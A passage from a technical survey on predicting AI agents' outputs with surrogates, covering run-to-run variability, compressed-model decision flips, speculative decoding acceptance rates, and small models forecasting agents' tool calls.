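In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to the Paginator class. The runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the model searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task. This shows that a trivial difference can precede opposite outcomes, but it doesn't show how often that happens, since runs that ended in the same result also diverged early.

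The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in the share of tasks solved. Results on individual tasks were much less predictable. With sampling and the more elaborate of the two scaffolds, DeepSWE solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that it would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% on all five, so five attempts would include both successes and failures on about 37% of the tasks. Temperature zero did not remove this variation. With the same scaffold, allowing Devstral-2 five attempts instead of one raised its success rate by 24.9 points, the largest gain in the study.

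Temperature also changed the average solve rate. With the simpler scaffold, DeepSWE solved 31.4% of tasks when sampling and 20.4% at temperature zero, so a copy run at temperature zero would have underestimated the solve rate of an agent that samples.

Tests that record only success or failure can hide differences in what an agent does. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave two small models 50 tasks in a simulated medical records system, such as recording a measurement or ordering a test. Each model did every task five times at a nearly deterministic temperature of 0.05 and five times at 0.7. The researchers compared the orders placed as well as the pass or fail results. The table covers the tasks in which the agent placed an order in at least one of the five runs.

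| Model and temperature | Tasks with an order | Orders differed | Verdict differed | Chance that two runs have the same orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 0.05 | 20 | 3 | 0 | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 0.05 | 21 | 11 | 8 | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 0.7 | 43 | 43 | 21 | 22% |

The last column shows the accuracy of a predictor that runs an exact copy once and forecasts that the original will give the same orders. For Llama at temperature 0.7, this forecast would be wrong almost four times out of five.

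Some of the differences were technical, such as sending an order to an address that the real server would reject. Others affected the medical content. Given the same blood pressure reading, Llama recorded "118/77" under the code for systolic pressure in one run, 118 under the code for diastolic pressure in another, and 77 under the diastolic code in a third. In 26 of the 43 tasks, it placed an order in some runs and none in others.

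In 22 of those 43 tasks, the orders differed but the verdict stayed the same, nearly always a failure. Bellibatlu and colleagues found no task in which an agent passed every time while ordering different things, so their evidence is about agents that fail in inconsistent ways. The models were small and compressed to 4 bits, and many of their errors came from having to write their own server requests. The researchers accept that a frontier model might show none of this inconsistency.

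They also checked their own serving set-up. At temperature zero, with one request at a time, 20 repeated calls gave identical text in all 12 conditions. When other requests shared the server, the text varied in four of the 12.

### Compressed copies

A compressed copy is the surrogate closest to the original, and the natural standard for judging its score is the score of an exact copy. If the target cooperates with probability 0.7 and the compressed copy with probability 0.6, one run of the compressed copy matches the target 54% of the time, compared with 58% for an exact copy. Predicting whichever choice the copy makes more often is right 70% of the time with either copy.

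*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 19 open models with 802 altered copies. Some copies stored their weights in fewer bits, some lacked certain weights or whole layers, and others had random noise added. Each copy predicted each token from the same preceding text as the original model (a *forced prefix*), so its earlier errors could not accumulate. Felicio counted a "flip" wherever the copy's most likely token differed from the original's.

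The share of positions where the most likely token flipped was close to the average total variation distance between the two models' predictions. The median ratio was 1.05, and for 95% of the copies it was between 0.89 and 1.29. If the average distance is 0.04, the most likely token should flip at about 4% of positions. In two mixture-of-experts models compressed to 4 bits, changes in routing accounted for 7% to 15% of the flips.

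The ratio is close to 1 in practice because compression disturbs the models' scores in much the same way as random noise. The mathematics alone does not guarantee this. Felicio proves that a flip requires a distance of at least half the gap between the original's two most likely tokens, but this bound would allow far more flips than the copies produced.

Developers usually report a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

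KL(P, Q) = Σ P(v) log(P(v) / Q(v))

KL divergence is a misleading guide to flips because, for small disturbances, the number of flips grows in proportion to the disturbance while KL grows with its square. Halving the KL therefore removes only about 29% of the flips. The versions of Gemma 3 that Google trained to tolerate compression had 29% to 57% of the KL of ordinary compressed versions, but 55% to 77% of the flips.

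The other reason is that the reported KL is an average over all tokens. Suppose one copy has a KL of 0.01 at every token, while another has 0.04 at one token in four and 0 at the rest, so both average 0.01. Flips scale with the square root of each token's KL, which averages 0.1 for the first copy and 0.05 for the second, so the second should have about half as many flips. Mathematics problems resemble the second case because most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence, which is more evenly spread in ordinary prose.

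Within one model and one set of texts, KL almost always ranked copies correctly by their number of flips. When Felicio compared copies across different models and texts, KL ranked 10.8% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 1.3% for total variation. These figures exclude pairs with nearly equal flip rates.

Computer code was the hardest test. Felicio registered predictions in advance for eight of the models on Python programs. The ratio of flips to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight, while three predictions about KL each failed for at least half. In a later test on three new models, the ratio on code fell slightly below 1 for one model and to 0.91 for another, so total variation would have overestimated the second model's flips by about 10%.

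A flip's effect on prediction accuracy depends on whether the target samples its actions. Suppose the target samples one action with probability 0.52 and another with probability 0.48, and compression reverses the two. A predictor that relies on the compressed copy is right 48% of the time instead of 52%. Felicio's proof implies that forecasting the copy's most likely outcome lowers accuracy by at most twice the total variation distance between copy and target. But if the target always takes its most likely option, a flip makes the forecast wrong every time.

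Flips can also affect the final answer very differently. Felicio compared two ways of removing weights from Gemma-3-4B that gave the same KL on mathematics problems and nearly the same number of flips. One lowered the model's accuracy by 33.3 percentage points and the other raised it by 4.8. The flip rates also do not measure how far a compressed copy would drift from its original when continuing its own text, because every copy had a forced prefix.

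## What do draft-model acceptance rates show about small models predicting large ones?

To save time, software that runs large language models often uses a small model to guess the large one's next few tokens. This technique, called speculative decoding, has also produced many measurements of how well one model predicts another. *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (Zhou, Nie and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek, Qwen, Xiaomi and NVIDIA among the developers whose recent models support speculative decoding.

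The usual measure is the acceptance rate, the probability that the large model keeps a token proposed by the small one (the draft model). A predictor that has to commit to a forecast before the target acts will usually be right less often than this rate suggests, so a rate of 0.9 does not imply 90% accuracy.

### How speculative decoding works

To write a token, a processor has to read all of the model's weights from memory, and for a large model this often takes longer than the arithmetic. Checking six positions in one run therefore takes little more time than computing one. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, use this spare capacity in rounds of four steps:

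1. The draft model writes γ tokens, sampling each from its own distribution q.
2. The target reads all the guesses in a single run and computes its own distribution p at each position, including the one after the last guess.
3. The software goes through the guesses in order and keeps each guess x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
4. At the first rejection, it discards that guess and all later ones, then draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p − q). If it has kept every guess, it draws one extra token from the target's distribution.

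The earlier trading agent has probabilities of 0.6 for "hold", 0.3 for "sell" and 0.1 for "buy", while its surrogate has 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If the agent is the target and the surrogate is the draft model, the software always keeps a drafted "hold" or "sell", because the target gives both a higher probability than the draft model does. It keeps a drafted "buy" a third of the time (0.1/0.3) and otherwise replaces it with "hold" or "sell" with equal probability.

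The output has exactly the target model's probabilities. A token x enters the text as an accepted guess with probability min(p(x), q(x)) and as a replacement with probability p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)). These add up to p(x), the target's probability for x.

The acceptance rate, α, follows from the third step. The draft model proposes x with probability q(x), so the chance that the software keeps its guess is

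α = Σ q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = Σ min(p(x), q(x))

The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half their difference, so min(p, q) = ½(p + q − |p − q|). Each distribution sums to 1, which gives

α = 1 − ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)| = 1 − TV(p, q)

The acceptance rate is therefore one minus the total variation distance. For the trading agent it is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8, which is one minus the distance of 0.2 calculated earlier.

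A round always produces at least one token. It produces a second if the software keeps the first guess (probability α), a third if it also keeps the second guess (α²), and so on. If every guess has the same independent chance, the expected number of tokens per round is

1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1))/(1 − α)

With α = 0.8 and γ = 5, the formula gives (1 − 0.262)/0.2, or about 3.7 tokens. The target model produces one of those tokens, so on average the software keeps about 2.7 of the draft model's five guesses.

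### Why acceptance exceeds a predictor's hit rate

A *coupling* is a way of drawing two tokens together so that each still follows its own distribution. The acceptance step is a coupling of the draft model's token and the target model's, and no coupling can make them match with probability greater than 1 − TV. The acceptance step reaches this maximum by making the target's token depend on the draft's. The software starts with the draft token and replaces it only as often as needed to preserve the target model's distribution.

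A predictor doesn't get this help, because the target samples its token independently of the surrogate's guess. If the surrogate's guess is also sampled, the two match with probability Σ p(x)q(x), which is only 0.39 for the trading agent. In *Trees from Marginals*, Oda, Mathieu and colleagues (2026) describe a "naive" form of speculative decoding that keeps a guess only if a separate draw from the target matches it. They point out that this method can reject guesses even when the draft and the target are the same model.

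Two parties can do better than independent draws if they share random numbers. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, study two parties who each know only their own distribution and cannot communicate. They share one random number u between 0 and 1 for every possible token, and each picks the token with the smallest value of −ln(u)/probability. A token with a high u has a good chance of being the smallest for both. Daliri and colleagues prove that the two parties match with probability at least

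(1 − TV)/(1 + TV)

For the trading agent this guarantees 67%, and their exact formula gives 78%.

No method without communication can guarantee a match rate above this bound for every pair of distributions. Suppose three parties choose among three tokens. Each party excludes a different token and gives the other two probability ½ each. All three can never choose the same token, so at most one pair of parties can match at a time, and some pair must match at most a third of the time. The distance between any two of the distributions is ½, for which the bound is also a third.

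The table compares the trading agent with the draft model above and with an exact copy.

| Comparison | Draft model | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate (best coupling) | 80% | 100% |
| Draws with shared random numbers | 78% | 100% |
| Always forecasting the stand-in's most likely token | 60% | 60% |
| Independent draws | 39% | 46% |

The acceptance rate is the best of these measures for judging how close the two distributions are, because an exact copy scores 100% however random the target is. But it overstates how often a forecast will be right.

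The second row could apply to a predictor that has the target's random seed, if the target samples by the same rule. When Daliri and colleagues compared Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with its 2-billion-parameter version, this method often came close to the best possible match rate. A surrogate with the seed could predict individual tokens correctly nearly as often as its acceptance rate suggests.

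Some studies instead report how often a drafted token is the target's most likely one. This can differ greatly from the acceptance rate when two tokens are nearly tied. If the target gives two tokens probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the draft model reverses them, the models' top tokens differ, but the acceptance rate is still 98%. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (Sharma, 2026) calculates how close two distributions must be to guarantee the same top token. With only two possible tokens, a KL divergence of 0.0002 can be enough to change the top token if the target's probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, but it takes a divergence of about 0.49 if they are 0.95 and 0.05.

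### How acceptance depends on model size and family

Leviathan and colleagues measured acceptance for draft models of several sizes on text written by the target model. The most detailed recent study, *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (Meng, 2026), tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model as the target on all 500 problems of the MATH-500 mathematics benchmark. It used two 1.5-billion-parameter draft models, one from the same DeepSeek R1-Distill series as the target and the other a general-purpose Qwen model.

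| Target and task | Draft model | Target is larger by a factor of | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 137B, dialogue | 100M | 1,370 | 0.57 |
| LaMDA 137B, dialogue | 2B | 69 | 0.71 |
| LaMDA 137B, dialogue | 8B | 17 | 0.74 |
| T5-XXL 11B, translation | Table of token pairs | – | 0.19 |
| T5-XXL 11B, translation | 77M | 143 | 0.62 |
| T5-XXL 11B, translation | 800M | 14 | 0.71 |
| R1-Distill 7B, mathematics | 1.5B, same family | 5 | 0.92 |
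| R1-Distill 7B, mathematics | 1.5B, other family | 5 | about 0.80 |

Meng doesn't give an overall acceptance rate for the draft model from the other family, but the target accepted an average of 2.67 of that model's five guesses, which corresponds to a constant rate of about 0.80 per guess.

Some of what a large model writes is very easy to predict. The table of token pairs uses only the previous token, yet the target model would accept about a fifth of its guesses. Improving the draft model raises the acceptance rate a lot at first and then progressively less. For LaMDA, going from 100 million to 2 billion parameters added 14 percentage points, and going from 2 to 8 billion added only three.

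The rows don't isolate the effect of size, because the tasks and sampling temperatures also differ. Meng sampled at temperature 0.6 and Leviathan and colleagues at 1, and acceptance tends to be higher at lower temperatures, where the distributions are sharper. Meng's two draft models have the same size and task, so neither explains the gap of about 12 points between them, which most likely comes from their training. DeepSeek trained both R1-Distill models on the output of its larger model R1. Even the "other family" model is related to the target, because DeepSeek built the 7B target from a Qwen model. A surrogate with no common ancestry with the target might do worse than 0.80.

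Most recent studies pair models of fairly similar size, but *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (Kumar, Dao and May, 2026) pairs Llama 3.1 70B with a 1B draft model. While the 70B target checks one set of guesses, the draft model prepares for the likely outcomes, including the token that the target will put in place of a rejected guess. It makes a shortlist from its own most likely remaining tokens. These shortlists predicted the target's token with up to 90% accuracy, though they failed more often at higher temperatures. A small model can therefore be useful for listing what a much larger one might write, even where its first guess is wrong.

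### How acceptance depends on position and on the word

Researchers had reported that acceptance falls as a text gets longer. Meng notes that nearly all the evidence came from draft models trained on texts much shorter than those they later had to predict. Neither of Meng's draft models was trained to imitate the target model, so they can be used to test whether acceptance falls with length without that mismatch.

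Meng recorded about 1.78 million rounds of speculative decoding, with five guesses each, on solutions of up to 16,384 tokens. To avoid comparing easy problems with hard ones, Meng compared the first and second halves of each solution. The acceptance rate did not fall in the second half. With sampling, it rose by one percentage point for the same-family draft model and three points for the other draft model.

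Between 30% and 45% of the rise came from a change in content, since the later parts of a solution contain more numbers and mathematical operators. Meng also excluded solutions in which the target model kept rechecking its work until it ran out of space, because the draft model predicted such text almost perfectly. The results are well supported up to about 8,000 tokens, but only 11 of the sampled solutions reached 12,000.

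Acceptance depended much more on the kind of word than on its position. Numbers and operators had acceptance rates of at least 0.93 with both draft models. For proposed words that signal reconsideration, such as "wait", "however" or "check", the rate was 0.79 with the same-family draft model and 0.44 with the other.

The target's randomness can't explain these low rates, because an exact copy of the target would have a rate of 1 at every word. The two models differ in how likely they are to stop and reconsider. A temperature test supports this. When the temperature was raised from 0.3 to 0.9, the share of proposed reconsideration words that were the target's most likely token fell from 71% to 52%, but the acceptance rate barely changed (0.79 and 0.81).

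More training did not remove the problem. Meng trained the same-family model further on about 10,000 correct solutions. One version gave extra weight to reconsideration words, and another to positions where the next token was uncertain. Neither produced more tokens per round than plain training on the same solutions, which gave no clear gain over the original model.

### Why another study found rates near 0.5

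*Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (Abdellatif, 2026) reports much lower figures. The draft model was TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and the target was Llama 2 7B compressed to 4 bits. The average acceptance rate was 0.57 for chat, 0.54 for code, 0.53 for school arithmetic problems and 0.52 for algebra, measured over 50 prompts per domain with up to 64 tokens of output per prompt.

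At least part of the gap comes from how Abdellatif calculated the average. The draft model proposed a branching tree of candidates, starting with its three most likely tokens and continuing each with up to two more. Abdellatif averaged min(1, p/q) over all the candidates, weighting them equally. In ordinary speculative decoding, the draft model's third choice hardly affects the acceptance rate because the model rarely proposes it.

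Suppose the draft model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the target gives them 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. The ordinary acceptance rate is 0.90 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.93. With p as the target's probability and q as the draft's, the three values of min(1, p/q) are 1, 0.25 and 0.5, and their unweighted average is 0.58. The two methods can therefore give very different results for the same pair of models.

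The choice of models probably matters too. TinyLlama shares Llama 2's design and vocabulary, but a different team trained it, and compression also changed the target model. Abdellatif's results don't show how much each factor contributes.

The comparison between domains is more informative than the absolute acceptance rates, because the models and the method stayed the same. Acceptance rose by only five percentage points from algebra to chat, where it was highest even though the target's next token was most uncertain. Abdellatif suggests that both models tend to produce the same stock conversational phrases, whereas in mathematics the small model is less reliable at finding the one correct number. Abdellatif also found no general decline in acceptance at later positions in the output. For the first guess in each tree, average acceptance was 0.52 in the first 32 tokens and 0.55 in the next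 32.

### Acceptance when the target is an agent

The plans, tool calls and final answers in an agent's text are not equally predictable. *TraceSpec* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, October 2026) measured acceptance while Qwen3 models worked on web research and software tasks, and also on 2,500 saved points from earlier runs. It reports tokens per round. The maximum is eight for DSpark, the drafter discussed here, because it guesses seven tokens at a time.

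On the saved points, with Qwen3-8B as the target at temperature zero, DSpark averaged 4.4 tokens per round when the agent was choosing an action, 4.1 when it was reflecting on results, 3.8 when it was planning and 3.4 when it was writing its final answer. By the formula above, the averages for actions and final answers correspond to constant acceptance rates of about 0.82 and 0.73. Final answers also had the lowest average with the 4B and 14B targets.

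Averages over a whole run can hide a decline. In live web research, DSpark's average rose from 3.6 tokens per round with contexts under 2,000 tokens to 5.5 with contexts of 16,000 to 32,000. But the mix of steps also changed as the context grew. Among actions from step 20 on, compared within the same tasks, the average fell from 6.2 with contexts of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens to 5.3 with longer ones. The same comparison in software tasks showed almost no change.

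Zhou and colleagues find that acceptance depends on how uncertain the target is about its next token. Of the ten benchmarks they ranked by this uncertainty, SWE-Bench, which consists of software problems, was highest and LiveCodeBench, which also tests programming, was lowest. With Qwen3-4B at temperature zero, DSpark averaged 5.8 tokens per round on the five most predictable benchmarks and 4.2 on the other five. Within a text, rejected guesses also tended to occur where the target was more uncertain.

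These agent results are less informative about surrogates than Meng's, because DSpark uses the target's own computation to predict it. Like EAGLE-3 and most other leading drafters, it takes as input the target's hidden states, the numbers that the target's layers compute while processing the text so far. Anyone using such a drafter has to run the target on that text first.

Eldenk, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) show in *Attention Drift* how much EAGLE-3 depends on this input. When they added random noise to the target's hidden states, at half the size of the states themselves, the number of accepted tokens fell to 5% of normal. The same relative amount of noise in the drafter's other input, which encodes the tokens, left it at 86%. They conclude that the drafter behaves more like extra layers on top of the target than like a separate model.

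The drafter also gets worse the further it guesses past the last hidden states it received. A version trained to guess two tokens ahead had an acceptance rate of 0.93 for its first guess and 0 for its sixteenth. A version trained to guess eight tokens ahead had rates of 0.91 and 0.50.

### From tokens to decisions

All these studies used a forced prefix, because the target corrects the draft model every few tokens. Acceptance rates, like the flip rates of compressed copies, therefore don't measure how well a surrogate would do when free running (continuing its own text, including any errors).

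*WAVEFRONT* (Nguyen and Huang, 2026) gives a sense of how much the target's real text helps. The first stage of its drafter predicts 15 positions at once without seeing any of the tokens in between. On school mathematics problems, its top choice matched the target's about 96% of the time at the first position and about 48% at the fifteenth. A free-running surrogate would have its own guesses for the tokens in between, so the 48% figure doesn't directly predict its accuracy.

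Even a draft model with a high acceptance rate per token has almost no chance of reproducing a long text. If each token had an independent 0.92 chance of matching, the chance of matching 1,000 in a row would be 0.92^1000, or about 6 × 10^-37. An even chance of matching all 1,000 would require a rate of about 0.9993. The independence assumption may fail over long stretches, but it fits Meng's data reasonably well over short ones. Under it, the target model would keep 3.92 of five guesses on average, and the observed figure was 3.94.

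The calculation is little help in predicting decisions, however, because different texts can lead to the same decision, as in the invoice example. The draft model might match the target's final answers much more often than its wording, but acceptance rates don't measure how often.

Acceptance rates do limit the surrogate's error on decisions that are only a few tokens away. If the surrogate is used as a draft model for the target, its text and the target's stay identical until the first rejection. The chance of any rejection is at most the sum of the rejection rates at each token, so the surrogate's probability for the decision can't be off by more than this sum. If the acceptance rate is 0.92 and the agent's next token is "approve" or "reject", the surrogate's probability of approval is off by at most 8 percentage points. If the decision comes at the fifth token, the limit is 40 points.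 From the thirteenth token on, the limit is above 100 points, so there is no guarantee.

This guarantee depends on the acceptance rate at the tokens that matter, which may be well below the average. Words like "wait" and "however" can mark where a model switches to another line of reasoning. They made up about 0.85% of the tokens in Meng's data, or about nine in a 1,000-token text. If the same-family model had an independent 0.79 chance of matching the target at each of these words, it would match all nine about 12% of the time. With a chance of 0.44, the other model would do so less than 0.1% of the time. Many of these words probably don't change the answer, so the effect on decisions should be smaller. But the average of 0.92 comes mostly from easy tokens, so it understates how often the draft and target models differ at these words.

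## How many steps ahead can a small model predict an agent?

An agent acts through tool calls, such as a search with a particular query or a terminal command. It makes far fewer tool calls than it writes tokens, and each call is closer to a decision than a token is. When an agent chooses from a fixed set of tools, a small model trained on the agent's past actions correctly predicts the next two actions about half the time. Without that training, small models usually get even the next action wrong.

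### Guessing the next action

Most of the evidence comes from speculative execution, which does for actions what speculative decoding does for tokens. An agent normally chooses an action, waits for the result and only then chooses the next one. A speculative system tries to get ahead:

1. While the agent is still working out its next action, a cheaper model guesses it.
2. The system carries out the guessed action in advance, either in a copy of the environment or only if the action has no lasting effects, as with a search.
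3. When the agent issues its real action, the system compares it with the guess. If the tool and all its arguments match, the result is already available. Otherwise the system discards the guess and carries out the real action.

The hit rate is the share of guesses that match the agent's choice. Unlike a draft model's acceptance rate, it directly measures forecasting accuracy, because that choice doesn't depend on the guess.

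*Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) measured hit rates in three settings. In chess, GPT-5 at low reasoning effort made three guesses at each move by GPT-5 at high effort, and one of them was right 54.7% of the time. In a simulated retail help desk, various models predicted 22% to 38% of the agent's tool calls. On questions that take several Wikipedia searches to answer, the hit rate reached 46% with three guesses.

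Only the chess result is purely about predicting a model's decision. In the retail setting, the predictor first had to guess what the customer would write. In the search setting, it had to guess what Wikipedia would return, because the agent's next search depended on that. But the chess predictor was the same model as its target with less time to think, so the result doesn't show what a smaller model could do.

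Predictions can be much less accurate when a model has less time to think. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculate While You Reason*, interrupted two agents built on 4-billion-parameter models just before each tool call and had the same model predict the call without its usual reasoning. The models predicted their own next call correctly only 25% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and task. Smaller models from the same families were right 4% to 33% of the time.

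Training can more than make up for a predictor's smaller size. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, recorded about 1,000 actions by Qwen3-32B on each of four sets of tasks. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model, about a fiftieth of the target's size, to produce the same actions without the reasoning that led to them. The table shows how often each predictor matched the target's next action on new tasks.

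| Tasks | Small model, untrained | Small model, trained | Target without reasoning | Target run again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAGI (planning) | 12.8% | 75.0% | 76.6% | 97.3% |
| TaskBench (planning) | 25.0% | 75.2% | 84.8% | 96.9% |
| τ²-bench (telecom support) | 8.0% | 63.7% | 42.5% | 65.0% |
| BFCL (tool use in conversation) | 2.0% | 66.7% | 62.6% | 91.9% |

On τ²-bench, a trained model with 4 billion parameters did about as well as a rerun of the target itself. It scored 69.5%, slightly above the rerun, but the test had only 14 tasks and the difference is within the margin of error. The rerun missed many of the target's recorded actions because they were sampled at temperature 0.6 and the rerun used temperature zero. On the other three sets, a rerun was still far better than any small model.

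The small model predicted poorly on benchmarks it wasn't trained on. The model trained on TaskBench predicted only 23.3% of the target's actions on OpenAGI, and the model trained on OpenAGI predicted 29.6% on TaskBench. Even within OpenAGI, accuracy fell from 82.2% on tasks whose sequence of actions also occurred in the training data to 64.5% on the rest. Much of what the small model learned was probably the target's routine for one kind of task.

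### What a memory of past runs adds

A predictor can also use an agent's record without any training. In *Speculate with Memory*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini predict agents running GPT-5.4 or GPT-5-mini. They gave it three kinds of notes, updated after every task: a table of which action tends to follow which, a store of past episodes from which the system retrieved those most like the current situation, and a list of the predictor's own repeated mistakes.

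| Tasks | What the model predicted | Without memory | With the best memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | Next action | 19.8% | 23.7% |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | Next action | 12.5% | 17.4% |
| τ²-bench (retail and airline support) | Reply, then next action | 12.7% | 19.9% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia search) | Search result, then next action | 20.5% | 27.5% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | Result of an action | 16.3% | 40.0% |
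| PDDL (planning puzzles) | Result of an action | 17.6% | 33.8% |

Memory helped most where the same situations kept coming up. In ALFWorld, adding records of earlier wrong guesses to the stored episodes raised accuracy from 23.8% to 38.6%. For the agents' own actions, the gains were only four to seven percentage points. The τ²-bench figures are far below those of Xu and colleagues, partly because the predictor here was untrained and had to guess the reply that came before the action. The two studies also used different agents and different parts of the benchmark.

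Successful runs were easier to predict than failed ones. On HotpotQA, the predictor with memory correctly predicted 34.6% of actions in successful runs and 18.5% in failed ones. Li and colleagues suggest that failing agents search more erratically. The average accuracy therefore overstates how well the predictor does on failed runs, which matter most to anyone using forecasts to avoid an agent's failures.

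### Several actions in a row

Predicting several actions in a row is much harder than predicting only the next one. *AOSPEC* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,921 recorded runs on Terminal-Bench, where agents work by typing commands. Predictions matched the next action 20.9% of the time, all of the next three actions 2.4% of the time, and all of the next five 1.2%.

Accuracy falls more slowly over longer sequences than it would if errors were independent, though Chen and colleagues describe the fall as a multiplicative collapse. If the predictor had an independent 20.9% chance of getting each action right, it would get three in a row right 0.209³ = 0.9% of the time and five in a row 0.209⁵ = 0.04% of the time. The observed rate for five actions is about 30 times higher.

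The likely reason is that some parts of a run are much more predictable than others. Suppose the predictor is right 83% of the time in 3% of situations, perhaps because the agent is following a set routine, and 19% of the time everywhere else. Its average accuracy is then 20.9%. It gets three actions in a row right 2.4% of the time and five in a row 1.2% of the time, which matches the data. Other mixtures would fit too, but any good fit needs correct predictions to cluster in this way. A predictor that has just been right several times is probably in a predictable stretch, so its next guess is more likely to be right than its average guess.

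Xu and colleagues' results show the same thing more directly. The table gives the trained model's accuracy at each position, counting later predictions only when all the earlier ones were right.

| Tasks | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAGI | 71% | 81% | 80% |
| TaskBench | 66% | 66% | 73% |
| τ²-bench | 64% | 63% | – |
| BFCL | 38% | 62% | – |

Accuracy didn't fall with distance. The first figure for BFCL is low partly because the model had no action to guess in a quarter of the rounds. Multiplying the figures along each row gives the chance of predicting every action in a chain correctly. For two actions, that chance is about 58% on OpenAGI, 44% on TaskBench and 40% on τ²-bench. For three, it is about 46% on OpenAGI and 32% on TaskBench.

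These tasks are also short. An OpenAGI task takes 4.2 steps on average. When Xu and colleagues let the small model guess up to five actions ahead, it reached a fifth guess in only 15% of rounds. It got all five right in 8% of rounds, or about half of the rounds in which it made five guesses.

### How errors compound

In these tests, the system discards everything after a wrong guess, so the later guesses that remain all follow a forced prefix of the target's real actions. A free-running surrogate has to continue from its own mistakes, and research on imitation learning describes how badly its predictions can degrade as a result.

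Suppose a surrogate makes a mistake with probability at most ε at each step while it is still on the target's path. In the worst case, it never recovers, and every step after the first mistake is also wrong. A first mistake at step t of a run with H steps then spoils H − t + 1 steps, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

ε(H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = εH(H + 1)/2

The upper limit on the surrogate's expected number of wrong steps grows with the square of the run's length. With ε = 0.01, the limit is 2.1 wrong steps in a run of 20 and 8.2 in a run of 40. If the surrogate were returned to the target's path after every mistake, the limits would be 0.2 and 0.4.

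*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) calls this squared growth "error compounding" and attributes it to the imitator's inability to recover from mistakes. An imitator learns from situations the target reached, so it may have no example of what the target would do after a mistake the target never made. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) gives an example in which squared growth is unavoidable for an imitator trained this way. The theorems are about how much worse the imitator performs, but the same argument applies to how many of its actions differ from the target's.

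The standard remedy is DAgger. As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it, the trainer runs the imitator, asks the expert for the correct action in each situation the imitator reached, adds the answers to the training data and trains again. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) reviews a proof that this can replace H² in the bound with μH, where μ limits the damage from a single mistake if the expert takes over afterwards. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, μ can be as large as H, which returns the bound to H².

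In *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) adapted the idea to small web agents. They had a stronger model find the first mistake in each failed run and rewrite the small agent's reasoning and actions from there. Small agents trained this way had task completion rates 5.5 to 10.7 percentage points higher than agents trained by several other methods, including plain imitation. Completing more tasks doesn't necessarily make them better predictors of the stronger model. Training a predictor this way would also require access to the target, since only running the target can show what it would do in situations it never reached.

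Even without the target's help, feedback from the environment can limit the effect of the surrogate's errors. If the invoice agent opens the invoice and then the spending policy, and its surrogate does the reverse, both have read the same two files after two steps. The surrogate got both actions wrong but can still predict the third. A failed command may also produce an error message that leads the surrogate back to the target's path. But if the surrogate deletes a file or sends an email that the target would not have sent, the two may never face the same situation again.

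### Results that nobody can guess

An agent's next action often depends on the result of the last one, and some results are impossible to work out from the text the agent has seen. According to Chen and colleagues, a model can predict the result of comparing two files, but nobody knows the accuracy figures from training a neural network until the training has run. Many results depend on hidden facts about the environment, such as the contents of files or which programs are running.

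Li and colleagues found a more mundane example on websites. Agents click a button by giving its number, which can change each time the page loads because the software that reads the page reassigns the numbers. A predictor that hasn't seen the page may know which button the agent will press but not its number. This was the main source of errors on both website benchmarks.

An exact copy of the target would face the same problem, since it also needs the results of its tool calls. Xu and colleagues avoided this by running each guessed action in a copy of the environment, so the small model had a real result before making its next guess. Chen and colleagues also run guessed actions in copies, but their copies cover only the file system, so they would not reveal another person's reply or tomorrow's share price.

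Many other results are routine. Chen and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to predict what a command would print, and its first guess matched the real output exactly 29.1% of the time, up from 2.4% before training. The untrained model reached 28.1% when allowed five guesses.

### Is an exact match too much to ask?

All these hit rates count a guess as wrong if any argument differs. Speculative systems need this rule because they can't safely reuse the result of a different action. The rule may be stricter than necessary for prediction alone, since two searches with slightly different wording can return the same page, and an agent that clicks button 12 instead of button 7 may be pressing the same button on a reloaded page. Exact matching therefore understates how well a surrogate predicts the agent's actions.

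*ConfSpec* (Liu and He, 2026) uses a looser standard for steps of reasoning, counting two steps as equivalent if the same final answers are about equally likely after either one. Testing this directly would take many runs, so a model judges it instead. A small model drafts several steps, the large model writes its own version of each, and the small model decides whether each pair is equivalent. If the small model is less than 90% confident, the large model decides.

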